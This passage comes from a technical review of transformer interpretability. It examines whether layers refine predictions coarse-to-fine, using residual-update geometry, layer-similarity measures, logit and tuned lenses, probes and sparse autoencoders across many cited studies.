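2. Include the untrained model, and space the other checkpoints so that each has had about twice as much training as the one before. Changes are often fastest early on.
3. Store every token's hidden state after each block, before the final normalisation. Report the first token separately, since its extreme length can distort averages.
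4. For each token and block, calculate the cosine similarity between input and output, the Euclidean distance between them, and the relative update size.
5. Calculate the orthogonal-update baseline for the cosine, $\|h_{l-1}\| / \|h_l\|$, from the lengths at the same checkpoint.
6. Compare each block output with the final state $h_L$ in the same way, using $\|h_l\| / \|h_L\|$ as the baseline.
7. Average over tokens last. Plot the results against depth for each checkpoint and against training time for each block.

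The baseline matters because the cosine between a block's input and output can rise even when the update stays orthogonal to the input. Suppose that early in training, the input to block 20 has length 50 and the block adds an orthogonal update of length 15. The cosine between input and output is 0.958. Later in training, the input has length 100 and the orthogonal update has length 20, which gives a cosine of 0.981. The block now changes its input more if measured by distance, which has grown from 15 to 20, but less if measured by relative update size, which has fallen from 0.30 to 0.20. Both cosines equal their baselines, so the update is as unrelated to its input as before.

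If refinement grew during training, the relative size of the updates between a block's input and output would fall in late blocks compared with early ones. Intermediate states would also become more similar to the final state than their baseline predicts. Across checkpoints, the outputs of early blocks might keep their direction while those of late blocks were still adjusting, though composition could produce the same pattern. None of these signs is conclusive, because a late block that had learned to do almost nothing would also make small updates. Establishing refinement also requires testing whether each block improves the prediction.

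### Direction and distance over training

Two studies come close to tracking both measures. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, compared more than 30 trained language models with randomly initialised ones. To measure how straight a token's path through the blocks is, they scaled every update to length 1, added the results and divided the number of blocks by the length of the sum:

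$$\text{line-shape score} = \frac{L}{\left\|\sum_{l=1}^{L} u_l / \|u_l\|\right\|}$$

A perfectly straight path scores 1, and a path of orthogonal updates would score $\sqrt{L}$, or about 5.7 for 32 blocks. The average score was 6.54 in untrained models and 4.25 in trained ones, and paths in Pythia 12B became straighter over training. The trained paths are still far from straight, since a score of 4.25 in a 32-block model corresponds to an average cosine of only about 0.025 between pairs of updates.

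Training also changed the distances between successive hidden states. These were about equal in untrained models, but after training, the length of the hidden state in most models grew by a similar factor at each block. If that factor were 1.1 and the updates were orthogonal to the hidden state, each update would be about 0.46 times as long as the hidden state at every depth. With updates of equal length, as in the untrained models, this ratio falls steadily with depth. So an untrained network, which refines nothing, already makes large relative changes before small ones, and training tends to flatten this decline, which is the opposite of what growing refinement predicts. Constant growth is only an approximation, and the sharp drop halfway through Llama 3.1 70B doesn't fit it.

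Another result from Aubry and colleagues fits refinement better. They compared how the blocks' updates respond to small changes in the input. In untrained models, the directions of strongest response were unrelated across blocks. In Pythia 6.9B and 12B, they became increasingly aligned during training, especially between neighbouring blocks. Blocks that repeated the same procedure would be aligned in this way. But two blocks can respond to small changes in the same way and still add different vectors, so the alignment doesn't show that they correct the same estimate.

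Gahtan and colleagues tracked similarity and relative update size in a 12-block model trained to predict Shakespeare's plays character by character. After 5,000 steps, the average CKA between neighbouring blocks was 0.96, and the average update was 0.32 times as long as the hidden state. Equal orthogonal updates would give about 0.81 and 0.47, so this model made smaller changes than accumulation predicts. However, its loss on unseen text had risen from 1.56 at step 1,500 to 3.46 by then, so it had badly overfitted, and its final figures are a poor guide to models that haven't.

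### Falling, steady and rising similarity

Kapil and Upla (2026), in *TGO-II*, followed a vision transformer, ViT-Small, through 100 passes over ImageNet-100, a 100-class image dataset. Throughout training, they compared the 12 blocks' hidden states for the classification token on the same 1,000 validation images. They used CKA and an older measure, SVCCA, which reduces each layer to its main directions of variation and calculates how well a linear map can match those of two layers. On both measures, the average similarity over all pairs of layers fell rapidly early in training and then levelled off.

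Kapil and Upla interpret the fall as growing specialisation, but they don't compare it with what accumulation would produce. If the updates are orthogonal and equal in length, the average CKA between different blocks is exactly 0.5 at any depth, because the values $l/m$ average to one half. A fall from a high value towards 0.5 would mean the updates had become less alike, while a fall below 0.5 would need another explanation, such as late updates growing longer or erasing earlier information.

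Kapil and Upla found that, at the end of training, layers 4 and 5 were the least similar neighbours, while neighbouring layers from 6 to 12 were consistently similar. This roughly fits a pattern of large changes followed by small ones. But they report the similarity of neighbouring layers only for the final epoch, so their study doesn't show whether training created this pattern.

Gahtan and colleagues measured how far effective depth fell below the orthogonal-update reference at checkpoints of four language models. A larger gap means the layers are more alike. In OLMo-2-1B, the gap was already about 40% after 21 billion tokens of training text. In OLMo-2-7B, it stayed at 40–41% between 412 billion and 3.5 trillion tokens, and in OLMo-2-13B, it stayed at 40–43% from random weights through 5 trillion tokens. But in Pythia-1.4B, the gap shrank steadily from 44% at 2 billion tokens to 26% at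 300 billion, which corresponds to a drop in average CKA between different blocks from about 0.93 to 0.69.

OLMo-2-13B had almost the same gap before it had learned anything, so the steady OLMo-2 result is not evidence that training makes layers similar. It also doesn't show that training changed nothing, because the same average could come from random weights at the start and from learned, related updates at the end.

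On a different measure, adjacent layers appear to become more similar as OLMo-2 7B trains. *StructLens* (Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues, 2026) links each token to the earlier token whose hidden state is nearest in Euclidean distance. The links form a tree for each layer, and two layers count as similar if their trees share many links. The study compared seven checkpoints on multiple-choice questions, from 1,000 steps of pretraining to the start of a later training stage. At the first checkpoint, the higher layers formed large groups with similar trees. As training progressed, these groups shrank and adjacent layers became more alike.

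The results differ in what the researchers compared as well as in what they found:

| Study | Model | What was compared | Change during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapil and Upla | ViT-Small | All pairs of layers, by CKA and SVCCA | Less alike, then steady |
| Gahtan and colleagues | OLMo-2, three sizes | All pairs of layers, by CKA | Nearly steady |
| Gahtan and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B | All pairs of layers, by CKA | Less alike |
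| Sakajo and colleagues | OLMo-2 7B | Adjacent layers, by shared links between tokens | More alike |
| Aubry and colleagues | Pythia 6.9B and 12B | Blocks' responses to small changes | More alike |

### Measure, model or data

Both results come from OLMo-2 7B, so a difference between models can't explain the conflict. The measures probably account for much of it. Gahtan and colleagues average over tokens, which discards the relationships between tokens within a passage. The trees record only those relationships. If a block adds the same vector to every token, the trees stay the same, but cosine similarity may fall. If a token is almost equally close to two earlier tokens, a tiny update can switch its link from one to the other while its cosine similarity stays near 1.

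The choice of layer pairs also matters. The shrinking groups that Sakajo and colleagues found suggest that some distant layers became less alike while neighbouring layers became more alike. If CKA followed the same pattern, the two trends could cancel out and leave the average over all pairs steady. The studies also used different test data, educational web passages in one and exam questions in the other. Measuring shared links and CKA between neighbouring layers on the same texts would show which of these differences matters.

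OLMo-2 and Pythia differ even when the measure and test texts are the same, so the difference must come from the models or their training. Their architectures and training data differ, and Gahtan and colleagues don't attribute the contrast to any single choice. They plot only 25 of the 35 planned checkpoints because some were unavailable or failed.

Some of Pythia's apparent change may come from the first token. In the finished Pythia-1.4B, the first token's hidden state was up to about 25 times as long as those of other tokens, compared with at most 1.5 times in OLMo-2-13B. Scaling every token's state to length 1 before averaging raised Pythia's final gap from 26% to 42%, close to its early value of 44%. If the same scaling left the early value unchanged, most of the decline would disappear. But using only the second token of each passage lowered the final gap to 14%, so removing the first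 token's influence doesn't always restore the high similarity.

Long vectors seem to explain part of the fall in Gemma-3-4B's gap during training. The gap fell from 44% with random weights to 2% after training, but only to 31% when every token vector was scaled to length 1. About two-thirds of the original fall therefore depends on differences in vector length between tokens.

Training data could also explain why the vision transformer's layers became less alike. Jiang and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that the training data changed the similarity profile. Kapil and Upla followed a single model on one dataset, so they can't separate the effect of the data from that of the task or architecture. Layer similarity can also stay stable while the way blocks work together changes. Kim and Lim found that blocks depend more on each other's results as pretraining proceeds.

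### Early layers settle first

Studies that compare the same layer at different checkpoints agree more with each other. In 2017, Raghu and colleagues showed with SVCCA that early layers of two image networks, one of them residual, settled sooner in training than later layers. Martinez and colleagues replicated the finding in 2024 with CKA on the Pythia language models. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) described both results in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* and tested the pattern with a third measure.

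The method goes through a fixed collection of text and tries to rebuild each hidden state from a few stored ones. Whenever the reconstruction is too inaccurate, it stores the new state and records the text and token that produced it. Two checkpoints count as similar if they store states for the same tokens. Because the method compares lists of tokens instead of vectors, a rotation between checkpoints doesn't affect it. When matching layers between separately trained copies of GPT-2 small, it was right 88% of the time, compared with 69% for CKA and 50% for SVCCA.

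Leask and colleagues applied the method every 10,000 training steps to three small Pythia models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and compared each checkpoint with the final one. Only the first two layers stopped changing before training ended, and they did so during the last third. At the second-to-last checkpoint, each layer was less similar to its final state than the layer before it.

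Part of this order follows from the architecture. Block 10's input depends on blocks 1 to 9, so its output can keep changing after its own weights have settled. To separate the effect of its weights from the effect of its input, a researcher could feed the same stored hidden states into block 10 at two checkpoints and compare the updates it computes. If the updates matched, any change in the block's output between those checkpoints would come from earlier blocks.

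Early settling is equally compatible with refinement and composition. A rough representation could become fixed while later blocks are still learning to correct it, or early blocks could finish learning simple components while later blocks are still learning to combine them.

### Simple patterns first in training, without an order across layers

A network can learn patterns in a different order from the one in which its layers compute them. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) give an example in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*. They trained a transformer with a single block and three attention heads on artificial sequences. Each token depended on the previous 12, which were divided into three groups of four. The nearest group had the most influence and the furthest had the least.

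By step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the nearest group. By step 300, one head had moved to the middle group, and by step 1,000 each head had specialised in a different group. The researchers also trained models that could use only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. The full model's predictions first approached those of the 4-token model, then the 8-token model and finally the 12-token model. Its predictions therefore went from coarse to fine during training, in the sense that a rough guess gradually improved.

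The finished model has no such order across depth, because its three heads work in parallel within one block and their contributions are added. The order during training depends on how much each group helps the prediction. When Yüksel and colleagues gave the groups equal influence, the model learned one first and the other two together. The order doesn't depend on residual addition, because removing the residual connections and normalisation barely changed the stages.

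Large language models show a similar mismatch between training time and depth. In OLMo-2 7B, Sakajo and colleagues looked for runs of consecutive tokens that are linked into one piece of the tree. Shorter runs became detectable earlier in training than longer ones. At layer 18, the share of five-token pieces that were consecutive rose sharply only after 500,000 steps. If "coarse" means global structure, this order is fine to coarse. But in the trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, runs of three, four and five tokens all become more common towards the middle layers and less common after them, with no matching progression from short to long.

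## Predictions read from intermediate layers

If "coarse" means a rough guess at the output, the most direct test is to read a prediction from every layer and check whether these predictions get closer to the final one in later layers. The hidden state has the same length after every block, so researchers can feed an intermediate state into the output matrix that normally receives only the last one. Methods of this kind are called lenses.

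### The logit lens

The logit lens dates from 2020. A model's final word scores, or logits, depend on an intermediate hidden state as follows, where $W_U$ is the output matrix:

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\text{Norm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} u_k\Big)$$

The logit lens sets all the remaining updates to zero:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_l)$$

Researchers first tried the logit lens on GPT-2, where the decoded predictions approached the final one fairly steadily. Brothers and colleagues also used it to measure the falling loss on idioms. The lens has no trained parts, so a sensible early prediction can't be something the lens itself learned.

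The method works badly on many other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, found a similar pattern in Gemma-2-2B. At the word "musical" in an article about the Fourier transform, the lens returned "musical" up to layer 20 and "instrument" from layer 21. Over 1,000 Wikipedia passages, the lens switched from the input token to the next one at around layer 17 of 26.

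Gemma uses the same table of vectors for its embeddings and its output matrix, so a state that is still close to its embedding gets the highest score for its own token. Reading "musical" from an early layer at the word "musical" therefore reflects the input token and is not a rough guess at the next word. The early state could still contain information about the next word, in directions that the output matrix doesn't pick up.

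The logit lens also favours some words over others. The tuned-lens paper measured this bias with KL divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average prediction differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the average predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models it compared (160 million and 12 billion parameters) differed by 0.0068 bits. Some of the change in the lens's predictions across layers is therefore due to this bias shrinking.

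### The tuned lens

The tuned lens, from 2023, adds a trained correction for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

The vector $b_l$ approximates the average of the missing updates, which the logit lens wrongly treats as zero. The matrix $A_l$ converts the directions that layer $l$ uses into those that the output matrix uses. Training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$, but not the model, to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's prediction. The lens therefore learns to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is the correct word.

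Tuned-lens predictions had much less bias than logit-lens predictions and lower perplexity in every model family tested. They also improved with each successive layer, as expected if layers gradually refine a prediction. But for a model with 4,096-dimensional hidden states, the correction's matrix $A_l$ alone contains about 16.8 million numbers per layer, so the lens could compute part of the prediction itself.

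To check this, the researchers found the directions in the hidden state that most affected the lens and erased them from the model. At layer 18 of the 24-block Pythia-410M, a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. In Pythia-160M, they also tested whether replacing part of the state changed the lens's and the model's predictions in the same way. The agreement was weaker in earlier layers, so the causal evidence for the lens is weakest in the layers that claims about the model's first guesses rely on.

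### Frequent words first

Gupta and colleagues used tuned lenses to examine GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They cut Wikipedia passages at random points and recorded each layer's top prediction for the next token. They sorted these predictions by how common each token is in Wikipedia. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text.

In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top guesses after the first block were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Rarer words replaced them in later layers. By the last layer, the model had changed about 80% of its first-block guesses from the top ten and nearly all of those outside the thousand most common tokens. The other three models showed the same pattern, and the researchers reported that roughly 60–80% of early guesses later changed across models.

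The proposed explanation for this "guess-then-refine" pattern is that the early layers have gathered little context, so the best available guess is a word that is common in text generally.

Some predictions read from early layers already match the model's final prediction. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained lenses on eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. After the first block, the top guess matched the final prediction at about 20–33% of positions, and the top five guesses contained it about twice as often. The logit lens recovered it at about 1% of positions. Through the middle layers, the top guess's lead over the alternatives grew steadily, and most of the extra layers in deeper models were in this stretch. This fits the idea that extra depth improves a prediction, though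 the study is correlational.

### Does the guess belong to the model or the lens?

The way a tuned lens learns could produce frequent early guesses by itself. Suppose that all a lens can recover from an early state is that the current word is "in". In 100 such contexts, the model will eventually be almost certain of "the" in 10, and of a different word in each of the other 90. The lens can't tell the contexts apart, so it has to give them all one prediction $q$. The $q$ that minimises the average KL divergence from the final predictions $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ is their mean:

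$$q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

This gives "the" 10% and each of the other words 1%. The lens's top prediction is "the" in all 100 contexts, although the model's final prediction is "the" in only 10. The frequent word appears because the lens learned the averages during training, so the early blocks need not have predicted anything.

In *Bigram Subnetworks (2025)*, a tuned lens applied directly to the embeddings, before any block had acted, produced predictions that correlated above 0.90 with those of a bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous one alone. The paper concludes that the logit lens may be too weak to find many intermediate predictions, and that the tuned lens may be so strong that it finds false ones.

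Gupta and colleagues tested for such a bias in several ways. They first compared each token's average probability under the lens with its average at the final layer, and found that the two matched. Training a lens pushes these averages together anyway, and the match doesn't answer the objection. The averages would also match in the example, where "the" has an average probability of 10% under both the lens and the model but is the top guess ten times as often under the lens.

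They also argue that a biased lens would favour frequent tokens at every layer, whereas the lens favours them only in early layers. But a lens predicts tokens by their overall frequency only when it can recover little from the state, which is most likely in early layers, so a biased lens could produce the same pattern.

The best control was to retrain the lens while cutting the influence of "the" on the training loss by a factor of 1,000. If a lens with no useful information could set every probability separately, this would reduce the probability of "the" in the example from 10% to about 0.01%. But in Pythia-6.9B, "the" remained the second most common top guess in early layers. This is good evidence against the idea that frequent tokens dominate only because they contribute most to the lens's training.

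The control doesn't fully settle the question, because a tuned lens can't set every probability separately. It keeps the model's output matrix, so the probabilities of words with similar output vectors tend to rise and fall together. Training that raises the probabilities of "a" and "this" could therefore keep the probability of "the" high as well. The control also changed only one token.

A better comparison would be a lens trained on states that contain only the current token. *Darkness Visible (2026)* reports such figures for a 12-layer model and 204,800 tokens of text. The tuned lens's top prediction was the correct next token 3.5% of the time at the embedding, 9.0% after the first block and 39.0% after the last. The first block therefore made information available that the lens couldn't extract from the embedding. Training lenses on shuffled and random targets as well as the real ones,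 as *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context (2026)* does, would also help.

The evidence supports a modest version of guess-then-refine: a lens can recover more information about the final prediction at deeper layers. Whether early blocks represent "the" as a guess that later blocks use and correct is a separate claim. The final word would also become easier to decode with depth if the layers were composing it from parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside (2026)* similarly warns that a tuned lens mainly reveals what a model is likely to predict and may hide the steps by which it gets there.

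### Answer options, facts and word classes

Gupta and colleagues also studied how many layers a prediction needs in different tasks. They first had models answer questions with fixed options, such as A to D in the MMLU exam benchmark, or "positive" and "negative" for the sentiment of a film review. Each prompt began with four worked examples. The valid options rose to the top ranks in the first half of the network, and their order changed in the second half until one ended up first. For the exam questions, the top-ranked letter kept switching, with some preference for A in the middle layers. For the reviews, "positive" ranked above "negative" on average until the last layer.

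This is a clearer case of coarse to fine than the frequent-word result, because the early stage narrows the answer to the right kind of token and the later stage picks one. The lens falling back to an average prediction could still contribute to this result, since it might learn that prompts in this format end in a letter.

The researchers therefore ran a test called activation patching, which doesn't depend on a lens. They took the hidden state at the answer position from a film-review prompt and inserted it at the same layer while Pythia-6.9B was processing an exam question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in later ones. The change came at about the depth where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. The two depths also matched in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, but not in Llama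 3 8B, where the lens placed the invalid answer "neutral" and lower-case letters among the top options.

Patching shows that by the middle of the network, the state at the answer position determines which kind of answer the model gives. It provides less evidence about how the state came to do so. After an early patch, the remaining attention layers can still read the exam question from the other tokens and replace what the researchers inserted. The same result could occur even if the options were not a rough version of the answer, and it doesn't test the claim about frequent words, which concerns much earlier layers.

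The second study used factual prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in", and included only cases that the models answered correctly. For each token of the answer, the researchers recorded the average layer at which it first became the top guess:

| Answer token | Pythia-6.9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Only token of a one-token answer | About 15 | About 20 |
| First token of a longer answer | About 25 | About 25 |

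Both models have 32 blocks. Later tokens in an answer appeared at earlier layers: in three-token answers, Pythia's first, second and third tokens appeared at around layers 27, 20 and 12. This would make sense if the model has to retrieve a fact to produce "New", while "York" follows easily from "New". Names are rare words, so a lens's bias toward common words can't explain why they appear. When the models gave wrong answers, the first token of a longer answer didn't need more layers than a one-token answer, so the gap in the table may be specific to successful recall.

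The third study sorted predictions by word class. On average, determiners such as "the" first became the top guess around layer 5, and nouns, verbs and adjectives close to layer 20. Gupta and colleagues conclude that easier words need fewer layers.

The method exaggerates this difference. If a lens returned "the" at every position in early layers, every final prediction of "the" would count as an early success, even though the lens's output didn't depend on the context. The researchers also recorded the layer at which a word last enters the top rank, but this doesn't remove the problem, because a default guess that happens to be right can stay there from the early layers onward. A more informative measure would be how often an early guess of "the" survives to the final prediction. In Pythia-6.9B, about one in five first-block guesses from the ten most common tokens survive.

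The early-exit test has the same weakness. It checks whether the top guess at an intermediate layer already matches the final prediction. At layer 10, a match was almost twice as likely for function words and punctuation as for nouns, verbs and adjectives. The researchers decoded these guesses with the tuned lens, so the test can't independently confirm the lens's results.

### When predictions settle

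A prediction saturates when its top word stops changing before the last layer. Gupta and colleagues credit a 2022 study by Geva and colleagues with defining saturation. In that study, the top word stopped changing early, and later layers adjusted its lead over other words. A 2024 study by Lioubashevski and colleagues extended this to lower-ranked words and found that the top-ranked word settles first, then the second, then the third, and so on. This differs from the answer-option result, where a set of candidates forms before a winner emerges, but the two are compatible because several options can occupy the top ranks long before their order becomes fixed.

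Harder predictions seem to settle in later layers. The tuned-lens paper compared the depth at which Pythia-12B's predictions settled with the point in training at which the model's answer to the same question stopped changing. Across eleven multiple-choice tasks, the rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.16 to 0.66. In the 12-layer model studied in *Darkness Visible*, the prediction "Lincoln" after "Abraham" settled at the first block, while "second", in a sentence about the speed of light, became the top prediction only at the last block.

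Later layers also replace some correct guesses with wrong ones. In the same model, the tuned lens's top guess was correct in at least one layer for 47% of tokens, but in the final layer for only 39%. Later layers therefore replaced the right answer for at least 8% of all tokens, or about one in six of the tokens guessed correctly at any layer. Some of those correct guesses may have been lucky defaults, such as an early "the" that happened to be right. Even so, the prediction for an individual token can get worse while the average improves at every layer.

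The tuned-lens paper used tuned lenses to read predictions from each layer of BLOOM-560M and two GPT-Neo models on prompts that contained wrongly answered examples. Accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the final one. The late layers seem to have moved the prediction towards the pattern of wrong answers, which brought it closer to the model's final output but further from the correct answer.

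### Comparing states with final states

Mudarisov and colleagues compared intermediate states with final states, or endpoints, without using trained lenses. They did this for the last token of 1,024 passages in each of six models from the Gemma, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama families. An endpoint from another passage counts as a rival if it is closer to the intermediate state than that state's own endpoint is.

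From the first block onwards, states in all six models were closer to their own endpoint than to the average alternative, by both cosine and Euclidean distance. But in five of the models, hundreds of individual alternatives were at least as close as the state's own endpoint by Euclidean distance through many of their layers. The number generally fell in later layers.

A state's early closeness to its own endpoint is weaker evidence of refinement than it seems. Even in the orthogonal-update baseline, the state after block 1 points partly towards its own endpoint and not towards unrelated ones, so it would be closer to its own than to nearly all others without any refinement. The number of other endpoints that are closer must also reach zero at the last layer, where the state and its endpoint are identical.

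The last token contributes too. In a separate test, Mudarisov and colleagues compared passages that ended in the same token. At the first layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, 36% of the endpoints from these passages were rivals, compared with 6% from passages ending in other tokens. The average preference for the state's own endpoint remained in all six models, so it doesn't come entirely from the last token.

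The most informative result is that new rivals appear while the total is falling. By cosine distance, endpoints that had been farther away than a state's own endpoint became closer at a later layer, especially in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A straight path to the endpoint can't produce this. Let $y$ be the state's own endpoint and $y_j$ another one, and define

$$m_j(x) = x \cdot \left(\frac{y}{\|y\|} - \frac{y_j}{\|y_j\|}\right)$$

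Endpoint $j$ is a rival of state $x$ exactly when $m_j(x)$ is negative. On a straight path, every later state is a weighted average of $x$ and $y$, so its margin is the same weighted average of $m_j(x)$ and $m_j(y)$. Since no direction is closer to $y$ than $y$'s own, $m_j(y)$ can't be negative, so an endpoint that stops being a rival can't become one again.

In passages where new rivals appear, they rule out straight-line convergence, and therefore the geodesic assumption that Jiang and colleagues made for vision transformers. The representation could still be refined along a curved path. New rivals also don't show that a model is choosing between candidate words, because rivals are whole hidden states, and the distance between two endpoints only partly reflects how much their predictions differ. The correlation between cosine distance and KL divergence ranged from 0.25 in Mistral-7B to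 0.63 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. With Euclidean distance, few new rivals appeared through most of the network.

### Information that peaks before the last layer

Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *The Generalization Ridge*, found that information about the correct answer often peaks before the final layer, whereas it should be greatest there if every layer refined the prediction. Their method, InfoRidge, estimates the mutual information between a layer's hidden states and the embeddings of the correct next tokens, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They applied it to GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, mostly after fine-tuning them on a task.

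In one task, GPT-2 small had to continue number sequences that increase by a fixed step and wrap around at a fixed number, the modulus. The researchers trained it with a modulus of 13 and tested it on other moduli as well, reading answers from each of its 12 layers:

| Layer | Estimated information | Accuracy, modulus 13 | Accuracy, other moduli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.16 | 0% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0% | 40.7% |
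| 10 | 0.33 | 72.9% | 56.9% |
| 11 | 0.33 | 100% | 42.9% |
| 12 | 0.15 | 100% | 41.4% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that the middle-to-upper layers hold general information and the last layers specialise in memorised patterns. The accuracies partly support this, since layer 11 improved on the familiar modulus and got worse on the others. But the information estimate didn't change between layers 10 and 11, even though accuracy on the other moduli fell by 14 points. The estimate then halved between layers 11 and 12, where accuracy barely changed.

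The way they estimate information may explain the mismatch. They scale each hidden state to length 1 and calculate the similarity of every pair of inputs:

$$G_{ij} = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\|z_i - z_j\|^2\right)$$

They then divide this table by the sum of its diagonal, and compute an entropy from its eigenvalues $\lambda_k$:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_k \lambda_k \log \lambda_k$$

The information estimate is $H(Z) + H(Y) - H(Z,Y)$, where $Z$ is the hidden states, $Y$ is the answers, and $H(Z,Y)$ comes from multiplying their two similarity tables entry by entry. If the last block moves all the hidden states closer together, $H(Z)$ falls and the estimate can fall with it, even if the output matrix still separates every answer. A drop in the estimate therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost information.

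The peak also depends on depth. GPT-2 small showed no peak when the researchers cut it to 8 layers before fine-tuning it on family-relationship puzzles, a shallow peak with 9 layers and a clear one with all 12. In another test, they froze the model's weights and trained only a multiplier for each block's update. The final layers got smaller multipliers when the training data was unfamiliar than when it was familiar. This result supports the claim about specialisation without relying on the information estimate, and suggests that some late updates improve predictions only on inputs like those the model was trained on.

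In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) trained 482 lenses on the hidden states, attention parts and MLPs of Llama 3.3 70B. They found that the components where a behaviour was easiest to read were not necessarily those where intervening changed it most, which is a further reason to test layers by changing them.

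## Which features appear at which depth

A lens shows only what a hidden state implies about the output. The state also contains information about the input, such as a word's part of speech, a text's topic or the colour of an image patch. By finding the depth at which each kind of information becomes readable, we can test whether general categories appear before specific ones and whether global structure appears before local detail, which are two other meanings of "coarse to fine".

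### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states. To test whether block 5 encodes parts of speech, a researcher runs labelled sentences through the model, stores each token's hidden state $h_5$, and fits a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ so that

$$\text{softmax}(W h_5 + b)$$

gives the highest probability to the correct label. The model's own weights don't change. Repeating this at every block gives a curve of accuracy against depth.

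A successful probe shows that the state contains the information in a form that a simple classifier can extract, but not that the model uses that information. Unused information can remain in the residual stream for many layers. A powerful probe, like a tuned lens, can also compute part of the answer itself.

Changing a hidden state can reveal whether the model still uses the information in it. In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) had three language models complete sentences such as "Four months from May is". They shifted the hidden state of the month token towards the average state of another month, one layer at a time. This changed the answer mainly in the first two thirds of the layers. Shifting the last token's state towards states that lead to a different answer changed the answer mainly in the last third. A probe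 could probably still read "May" from the month token in the late layers, but changing it there has little effect, presumably because attention has already carried the month to the last token. Lad and colleagues had proposed a similar division between processing the input and forming the prediction.

Probes find only what researchers have labels for. Sparse autoencoders look for features without labels. A common type turns a hidden state $x$ into a list of numbers, keeps the $k$ largest and rebuilds the state from them:

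$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Training adjusts the matrices and $b$ to make $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Each entry of $z$ is one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the state. Because few features are active on any one input, a person can often look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and name what they have in common.

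The number of features in an autoencoder affects how specific they are. An autoencoder with a few hundred features may have to group sparrows with other birds, while a larger one can have a separate feature for sparrows. Researchers usually train a separate autoencoder on each layer, so a shift from general to specific features across layers could partly reflect the autoencoders' settings. Also, reconstructing a layer's activations well doesn't show that later blocks use a particular feature.

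### Language: from words to topics to the next word

In 2019, Tenney and colleagues probed BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions. They found that information becomes readable across its layers in the order of a classical text-analysis pipeline: parts of speech first, then sentence structure, then who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. This order runs from properties of single words to relations that can span several sentences, so it is fine to coarse if "coarse" means global structure. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) lists probing studies of BERT among the evidence that syntax and meaning are readable at specific depths.

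In newer language models, information about a whole text is often easiest to use in the middle layers. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used the hidden states of every layer to represent texts in 32 classification, clustering and ranking tasks. They tested transformers from the Pythia, Llama 3 and BERT families, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last. The average gain was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. They suggest that the last layers become too specialised in the training task, which for Pythia and Llama is predicting the next token.

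Feature studies also find that features serve a different purpose near the end of the model. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) examined autoencoder features that are active on a large share of tokens. Features in early layers mostly tracked structure, such as a token's position; those in middle layers tracked meaning; and those in the last layers related to the output. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes earlier work on multilingual models, in which representations of different languages grew more alike until about three-quarters of the way through the layers and then diverged. The order in these models is therefore roughly local, then global, then specific to the next word, and only the shift from global to specific resembles coarse-to-fine processing.

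Skean and colleagues link the peak in the middle to compression. In Pythia, the token states of a text spread over far fewer directions in the middle layers than at either end. This drop was mild in the attention and MLP outputs and larger after they were added to the residual stream, which the researchers took as a sign that residual connections filter out noise. But the first token's extremely long hidden state vector could produce the same pattern, because the residual stream would carry it from layer to layer even if the later updates were varied. That vector explained the apparent compression that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B.

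Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured more directly how much text a feature covers. In five language models with 160 million to 9 billion parameters, they counted how many consecutive tokens each autoencoder feature stayed active for. A feature for a grammatical ending might last one token, while one for the topic could last a paragraph. The median run length grew with depth, then levelled off or fell slightly in the last quarter of the layers. Features that are active more often also have longer runs by chance, so the researchers shuffled the tokens' positions, which keeps the frequencies but destroys the order. Shuffling removed most of the growth with depth, so frequency doesn't explain that part.

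They also measured how similar the hidden states of tokens $\tau$ positions apart are:

$$c_l(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi^{(l)}_{T-\tau} \cdot \phi^{(l)}_{T}\big]$$

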